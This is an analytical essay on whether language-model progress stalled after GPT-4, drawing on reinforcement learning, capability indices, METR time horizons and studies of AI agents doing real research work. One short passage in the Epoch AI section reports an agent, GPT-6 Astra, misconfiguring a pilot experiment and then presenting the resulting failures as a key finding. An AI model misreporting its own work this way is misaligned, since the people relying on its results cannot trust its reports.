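OpenAI's pretraining barely improved for almost three years after GPT-4, yet its models kept getting better at mathematics, science and programming. Most of that progress came from a new kind of training added after pretraining. If this training took models well past GPT-4, the plateau of 2024 was in pretraining rather than in language models generally.

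### How a model learns to reason

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary pretrained model. It can already write out a solution step by step, but it often makes a mistake and carries on regardless. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improves it by trial and error:

1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests.
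2. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning before each answer. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
3. The program gives a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in better attempts become more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.
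5. The developer repeats this with the adjusted model, often for thousands of rounds.

A common version weights each attempt by its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training moves the parameters along the average of (*r* − *r̄*) ∇ ln *π*(*y*|*x*), where *r* is an attempt's reward, *r̄* is the average reward, and *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to attempt *y* at problem *x*. The gradient ∇ ln *π*(*y*|*x*) points in the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest.

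The model can learn to reason well without being shown how. If attempts that double-check a step or abandon a bad approach reach the right answer more often, training makes those habits more common, and the reasoning usually gets longer. But if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that sometimes succeeds, and a supply of harder problems as the model improves.

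Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did far better than GPT-4o on science questions and competition mathematics without much more training compute. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that performance kept rising with the next reasoning model, o3, for which the company used about ten times as much compute for both training and reasoning.

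Other companies have also made reinforcement learning work. Microsoft AI (2026) developed its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from other companies' models, and designed its reinforcement learning for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Log-linear means that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount to the score. Returns on such a climb diminish steeply, but there is no point at which progress abruptly slows.

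### What longer answers buy

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. It gets all 20 right only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). If it uses more tokens to check its work and corrects four fifths of its mistakes, it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the whole solution right 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰), with no added knowledge.

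Inference compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so reasoning that is 30 times as long takes about 30 times as much compute. Developers can also use the compute for several separate attempts and choose among them, as Google did with Gemini Ultra on MMLU. On OpenAI's launch chart for o1, about 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score on AIME mathematics problems from roughly 20 to 80 per cent.

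### GPT-4o and o3

The best evidence that this training got past a plateau comes from comparing GPT-4o with o3. The two models have almost the same pretraining loss, but Lorica and others report capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3.

Those scores come from AECI, an index that Kaplan used in Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, according to oaoage. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary, calls it an internal Anthropic index. The writer Benjamin Todd describes Anthropic's index as its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), probably with more internal benchmarks. The public ECI gives slightly different scores:

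| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | – |

The public scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* and its list of record-holders. On these scores, o3 leads GPT-4o by about 19 points instead of 22, so the choice of index makes little difference. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 Turbo by only eight points on the public index. Distances on such an index are uncertain, but o3's lead over GPT-4o is large under any reasonable interpretation.

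GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. 极客慢生活 points out that a limit on pretraining loss could therefore block GPT-4.5 and allow o3, the stronger model.

The same effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have about the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Seven of the ten points gained came with 3.7 Sonnet, the company's first reasoning model.

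The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o3 also writes much longer answers than GPT-4o and can use tools such as a web browser and a Python interpreter. OpenAI may also have changed other parts of its later training. But a lower pretraining loss cannot explain the gain, so GPT-4's loss did not determine how capable a model could become.

Models without reasoning training also kept improving, but more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. At the slower rate, models would still have passed GPT-4, but progress would have looked much more like a plateau.

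If a new method caused the faster rate, each company's progress should speed up when it masters that method. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), argues that this happened. The 2024 acceleration in the ECI came from OpenAI, while Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning. But Anthropic had released its first reasoning model months before its own acceleration, and many people credit that acceleration to AI agents helping with research, so the timing does not prove that reinforcement learning caused both changes.

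### Time horizons from GPT-4 to GPT-5

METR's time horizons give another view of the same period. METR calculates them by fitting a curve to each model's results on a set of tasks, most of them in software. In the version that METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes, a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

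Here *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, and *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR put o3's 50 per cent horizon at 1.54 hours and its 80 per cent horizon at about 20 minutes, which makes *β* about 0.9. On this curve, o3 has an 18 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon | Time per doubling since the model above |
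|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 9 minutes | about 17 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1½ hours | about 3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | a little over 2 hours | about 7 months |

Each doubling time in the table is calculated from a single pair of models, so the times vary more than a fitted trend would. METR's first report on the measure, in March 2025, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's original plot, which fits the models of 2024 and 2025 better than the whole record. Epoch AI finds that growth became 40 per cent faster in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

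OpenAI's main models came close to a plateau between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and progress picked up again with the reasoning models. The wider evidence fits this pattern less neatly. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of the faster trend to February or March 2024, months before o1-preview, and finds that several models without reasoning training also fit the faster trend.

The time-horizon measure may explain part of this. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks, without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

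On this account, a modest gain in ability could raise a model's time horizon from 9 minutes to 30, even without reasoning training. GPT-4.5 reached about half an hour without it. DeepSeek's horizon rose from 18 minutes with V3 to 31 with R1-0528, a reasoning model, and that gain is also within the easy stretch. The horizons of o3 and GPT-5 are well past that stretch, so they are stronger evidence of progress.

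The exact time horizons are less reliable than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

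Each earlier version of GPT used more training compute than the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times its estimate for GPT-4. By Andrej Karpathy's rule of thumb, GPT-4.5 would have used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning became a better use of extra compute than pretraining. Before September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. Then they found ways to make tripling the compute for later training at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that a model trained with these methods needs roughly a tenth as much pretraining compute to reach the same performance.

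Epoch AI illustrates the saving with rough costs for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for later training. If the new methods achieve the same performance with $20 million of pretraining, the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. These figures exclude the cost of experiments, which probably rose.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but a larger model takes more time and compute to run through thousands of practice tasks, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more training problems. It was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks the company therefore improved a smaller model as far as it could in the time available. GPT-5 used less compute because of where OpenAI chose to put its effort, so the decrease is weak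 evidence about whether larger pretraining runs would have worked.

### Why GPT-5 looked like a plateau

Many people read GPT-5's release in August 2025 as a sign that progress had stopped. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that the new model was slightly better than earlier ones at some things and worse at others. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

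Newport compared pretraining to building a car and later training to tuning it. He argued that pretraining had brought a large improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but that after GPT-4 companies could only tune the models they had. The comparison suggests that later training brings small gains, which is hard to reconcile with o3's lead over GPT-4o. His claim that the gains are narrower than before is better supported, because reinforcement learning helps most where a program can check the answer.

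GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, up from 147.1 for o3 less than four months earlier. At the trend of 14 points a year, the expected score was about 151.4, well within GPT-5's error range of 147.3 to 156.4. GPT-5's time horizon was about half a doubling longer than o3's, close to METR's long-run rate. Both measures stayed on trend, but OpenAI had already released most of the improvement since GPT-4 in models with other names, such as o3.

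The name also raised expectations, because OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100 times with each earlier whole number in the series. The petition shows that many users preferred GPT-4o, but preference does not measure how hard a problem a model can solve. Marcus had a better objection, which test scores alone cannot refute. He did not hear many companies say the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024.

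### The case that this route has a plateau too

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the gains from reinforcement learning were a one-off and nearly over. He read OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 as showing that extra reinforcement learning raises scores only half as fast as longer reasoning. On the o1 chart, 100 times as much inference compute raised the model's score on AIME problems from 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much training raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent.

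In log-odds, that is a gain of about 1.4 for each tenfold increase in inference compute, but only 0.7 for each tenfold increase in training compute. In the o3 chart, scores rose from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. That is a gain of about 0.76 per tenfold increase, fairly close to the 0.7 in the other chart.

Returns are poor partly because a reward contains very little information. In pretraining, a model learns from every token what it should have predicted, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens to learn only whether its final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining for the same compute.

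These returns were worthwhile while reinforcement learning used little compute. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Three successive tenfold increases in reinforcement learning raise the total from 101 to 110, then 200, then 1,100. The first increase adds about 9% to the total, but the last makes it more than five times as large. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

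Ord then estimated how much compute another improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take. Each such improvement had used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research suggested that achieving the same gain through inference takes 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, the same gain would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute, which no company could afford.

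Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a company pays for training once, however many people use the model. If the model needs 30 times as many tokens to reach its headline scores, the company or its customers pay 30 times as much each time they want that performance. Ord saw longer reasoning as giving the model more time to solve a problem rather than making it more intelligent.

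His argument about costs is strong if the method stays fixed. Epoch AI gave a similar timing in September 2025, estimating that companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the current rate for much more than a year. But the slopes come mostly from one company's charts for one mathematics contest, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart.

Longer reasoning adds a cost to every answer, but better methods reduce that cost, just as they reduced the cost of pretraining. If the price of a fixed level of ability falls by 90 per cent a year, an answer that costs 30 times too much today will be affordable in about a year and a half.

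The best ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, slightly faster than 14 points a year. This rules out a general plateau soon after Ord wrote, but not the limit he described. OpenAI's pretraining loss had started falling again, so progress could have continued even if reinforcement learning had come to yield little for the compute it used.

### Where longer reasoning stops helping

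The British government's AI Security Institute published a more direct test of longer reasoning in June 2026. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than tests usually allow. They ran the models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests.

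On the five main benchmarks, each model had ten tries at every task, and in half of those tries the researchers told it whether each answer was right. On the cybersecurity tests, it had five tries, all with this feedback. A model could submit many answers during a try, and when its record grew too long, it replaced the older parts with a summary. The researchers counted a model as levelling off if, at the largest token budget, its score was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens.

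| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond usual budget | Models that levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | All six, within the usual budget |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed, with no clear pattern |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | None of six |
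| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mainly the two oldest, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Five of six without feedback, four with it |
| Hacking challenges | – | 50 million | – | None of ten |
| The Last Ones (one long simulated attack) | – | 100 million | – | Two of five |

The small gain on TerminalBench understates the effect of a larger budget, because the largest budget was only about a third above the usual one. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add roughly nine points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a tenfold increase would add only about one point, which is close to the threshold and helps explain the mixed results there.

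Longer reasoning eventually stops raising scores, but at a different point on each test. HealthBench scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, perhaps because more reasoning can't supply medical knowledge that a model lacks, though McFadyen and colleagues suspect that their setup and the AI judge that graded the answers also played a part. On The Last Ones, the oldest model levelled off at a low score and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one. This much variation between tests and models suggests that the plateaus are not built into the technology.

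Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets and needed fewer tokens to begin succeeding. Most of their advantage came from solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. On tasks they could solve at all, newer models used significantly fewer tokens in four of six benchmarks, but not in FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better with one long attempt than with ten separate attempts that used the same total number of tokens. But the study included only 12 FrontierMath problems, so one problem can change the result.

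These results support Ord's point about cost. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, going from the usual FrontierMath budget to the largest raises the cost of an attempt from $5 to $50 and the score by about 12 points. But the results count against the idea that progress now comes mainly from letting models think longer, because newer models solved more problems with the same budget. The study cannot show whether that improvement came from reinforcement learning or from pretraining.

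On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92 per cent of unsolved attempts ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens, so more tokens would often not have helped. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple setup throughout, and a better one might have led some of these models to try something new.

### Tests that were nearly unsolved at launch

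ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 per cent (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In November, on the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, as Mowshowitz reported in his reviews of the two models.

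Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model gained almost 30 points from a change in how it took the test, and McFadyen and colleagues had warned about this kind of dependence. Developers had also had eight months to prepare for this kind of puzzle. Even so, both companies' models went from solving almost none of the test to solving most of it in that time.

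Models took longer to score well on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2. o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, and Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026. On FrontierMath, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 1 per cent and GPT-5 about 25 per cent. By Todd's count, the best models had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He had predicted 32 per cent by the end of the year, and he was more optimistic than most forecasters.

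## Do gains on tests carry over to long, untidy work?

Most of the tests that models have mastered since 2024 have answers that a program can check, unlike a lot of paid work. A research project, for example, can take weeks, its aim may change along the way, and colleagues can disagree about whether the result is any good. The best current version of the plateau hypothesis is that models improve quickly at work that is easy to specify and check, but more slowly at long work with unclear goals.

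Gains on tests may carry over less well to long, untidy work because reinforcement learning needs a clear reward. Developers find it harder to use when nobody can define success exactly or when results are slow to appear, as when deciding what to research next, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the difference to last. He thinks people will hand over to AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential.

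The original hypothesis was that models get stuck at a certain level. In this version, they could keep improving at everything, but more slowly at untidy work than on tests. Testing it therefore requires measuring performance on untidy work on at least two dates, and much of the evidence covers only one.

On OpenAI's FrontierScience test, GPT-5.2 scored 77 per cent on Olympiad-style science problems but only 25 per cent on real research tasks. Fortune (2026) reported on an MIT study in which models did worse at text tasks from skilled legal and IT jobs than at those from construction and maintenance. Both results show that models are weaker at some kinds of work, but neither measures how fast they are improving at it.

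Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built GDPval, an older OpenAI test, from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. They found that the best models were improving roughly linearly over time and approaching the experts in quality. But each task came with a written brief, so the test didn't measure whether models could work out what needed doing.

### OpenAI's agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the best record of how performance on real work has changed over time. The company estimated how often its coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help, and grouped the tasks by how long each would take a person.

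| Estimated time for a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. In log-odds, the gains were 1.05 and 1.28, so the agents improved slightly more on the longer tasks. These results don't look like a plateau, and they don't suggest that length by itself slows progress.

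However, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the mix of tasks may have changed. The figures understate the improvement if researchers gave the agents harder work as they came to trust them, but overstate it if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves. Habits did change outside the company. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had submitted a task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

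OpenAI also found that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. These figures cover a single period, so they don't show how quickly agents improved.

They also fit the hypothesis rather badly. A program can test whether code for running a model is fast and correct, while spotting trouble in a training run seems to depend more on judgment. The monitoring tasks may have been shorter or more routine. Still, ease of checking is evidently not the only thing that affects where agents do well.

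OpenAI says people are "still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). But agents that fail at about two thirds of the longer tasks can still be very useful. In a survey for the same report, the median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents.

### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

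Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, had already argued against the idea that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In November he used the new data from OpenAI and similar data from Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete.

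He starts with the length of task that agents inside each company complete 80 per cent of the time. His ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He then converts the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into the 80 per cent time horizon that a model with that score should have on METR's tasks. He divides this by the internal figure to see how far the time horizon implied by benchmarks exceeds the one on real work.

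He repeats the comparison with the best model available on 1 September and with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development.

| Source of the predicted 80 per cent horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal figure | Multiple of Google's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI score of the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

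The conversion from index to time horizon is one weak point. No measure of AI ability has equal units, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, so a relationship that held for older models may not hold for new ones.

Naam's conversion gives the best model of 1 September an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. The 50 per cent horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 4.6 times its 80 per cent horizon. If the same ratio applies to the September model, it should succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 120 hours, or three working weeks. METR's own results, published the same week, put the best models at about one week. The multiple of 133 therefore looks about three times too high.

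The multiple of 33 is more plausible. If Naam also calculated it from 12 minutes, it implies an 80 per cent horizon of 6.6 hours and a 50 per cent horizon of about 30 hours, which is fairly close to METR's figure.

METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. METR mostly timed contractors, while OpenAI's figures are estimates of how long a task would take. A contractor new to a piece of software will probably need longer than an employee who works on it every day, so an "eight-hour task" may be easier in METR's set than at OpenAI. But applying ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for systematic errors in the human times would only reduce Naam's multiple from 33 to 14.

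Impossible tasks are a more awkward problem, and Naam lists them among the objections he answers. METR rates models on tasks that people have completed, but researchers sometimes ask for the impossible, such as making a flawed idea work. If more than one request in five were impossible, even the most capable agent would succeed less than 80 per cent of the time, however short the tasks were.

These weaknesses make the exact multiple unreliable, but there is probably still a gap. METR's chart is probably too optimistic as a forecast of what an agent will do unsupervised in an ordinary job.

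### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Each task has a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100 per cent means Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model.

In October the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones, which fits the hypothesis.

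A careful researcher would have caught some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's style but still designed a chart with far too much information.

Hong repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, and none met the standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to check its own work. The models did best at analysing a data center, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI would expect of a contractor.

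The result "None on any task" makes models look less capable than they are. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. If the researchers drop tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

The standard is also all or nothing. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65 per cent of the time, it meets all ten in only 1 per cent of attempts. At 82 per cent the figure is 14 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is 60 per cent. A model can therefore improve a great deal before it completes many tasks.

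The numbers in this example are close to the real ones. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent in November, up 17 points from Fable 5.1 in October, while GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved quickly and OpenAI's did not improve. Yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have roughly the same score on the ECI, so their test scores did not reflect the gap in their performance at this work.

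### METR's longer and vaguer tasks

METR updated its measurements of public models three days after Hong's results appeared. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) kept the basic method but added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

Models are still improving exponentially on checkable tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by *The Information* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. This is faster than Ajeya Cotra of METR expected. In January, her median forecast for the end of 2026 was tasks of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

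These horizons are becoming harder to measure. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so few were still too hard for the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated 50 per cent horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing people.

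Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of 50 week-long tasks, it would have to pay for 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three years of one person's time. Unless many people worked in parallel, the results would be out of date by the time the work was finished.

The open-ended tasks are the closest METR comes to testing the new hypothesis, and the models did badly on them. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised by these results and called for much more work on the question.

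These results are from one date, and a score of zero useful evaluations is compatible with rapid progress, just as GPT-4's score of 1 per cent on AIME problems was.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

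If that is right, gains on tests carry over to at least one kind of long, untidy work, AI research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the doubled rate refers to performance on well-specified tasks. Narayanan also argues that helping each researcher do more does not guarantee faster progress, because individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. Epoch AI's early answer is that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D (Owen 2026).

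### Hard problems with checkable answers

Mathematics shows how far models can get on very hard work when the result can be checked. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the unit distance problem, which mathematicians had worked on for 80 years. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős had conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and the model disproved this.

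By early December, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved within six months, by djbinder's count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Experts had failed for decades to solve some of these problems, so neither difficulty nor the time a problem takes people can explain what holds models back at Epoch AI. Unclear goals could be the obstacle, but mathematics is tidy in other ways too. The question does not change while someone is working on it, and almost everything a solver needs is in published papers, whereas an employee has to know what colleagues want and what the company tried last year.

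Failed attempts also matter less in mathematics when a program can check the proofs. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, and a program can reject every faulty proof. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is about 95 per cent. An agent with a 1 per cent success rate at writing reports would be useless, because someone would have to read all 300 to find the good ones. The same ability can therefore produce famous results in mathematics but hardly any finished work in fields where people have to check every attempt.

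### A low level or a slow rate?

A model can fall far short of professional work and still be improving quickly. Only some of the evidence can tell these two apart:

| Evidence | Dates covered | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research tasks, by length | March and October 2026 | Low level, fast improvement |
| Epoch AI's own work | October and November 2026 | Low level, improvement at one company |
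| METR's time horizons | Models since 2019 | Fast improvement on checkable tasks |
| OpenAI's research tasks, by type | August to October 2026, combined | Level only |
| METR's open-ended tasks | November 2026 | Level only |
| FrontierScience | One model's scores | Level only |

Naam argues that the rate is low as well as the level. He finds that between June and October the 80 per cent horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. The success rates for March and October allow a rough check. If each band of tasks counts as its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's formula for the chance of success gives these horizons:

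| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80 per cent horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes and has hardly grown. But the 50 per cent horizon has grown 2.6-fold in seven months, not much slower than the trend on METR's tasks. Whether agents are improving quickly at real research therefore depends on how reliable they need to be.

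The 50 per cent figures are more reliable because they need less extrapolation from tasks of two to eight hours. If the October success rate for the longer tasks had been 32 per cent instead of 35, the 80 per cent horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16. The slow growth in the 80 per cent horizon could be real, perhaps because agents fail at many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information. It could also come from a change in the tasks researchers assigned, or from a few impossible requests.

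The data give some support to the idea that models improve more slowly on untidy work, especially where the work has to be right nearly every time, but they do not show that progress has stopped. A third set of success rates, calculated in the same way, would help show how fast reliability is improving, but OpenAI has given no date for another update.
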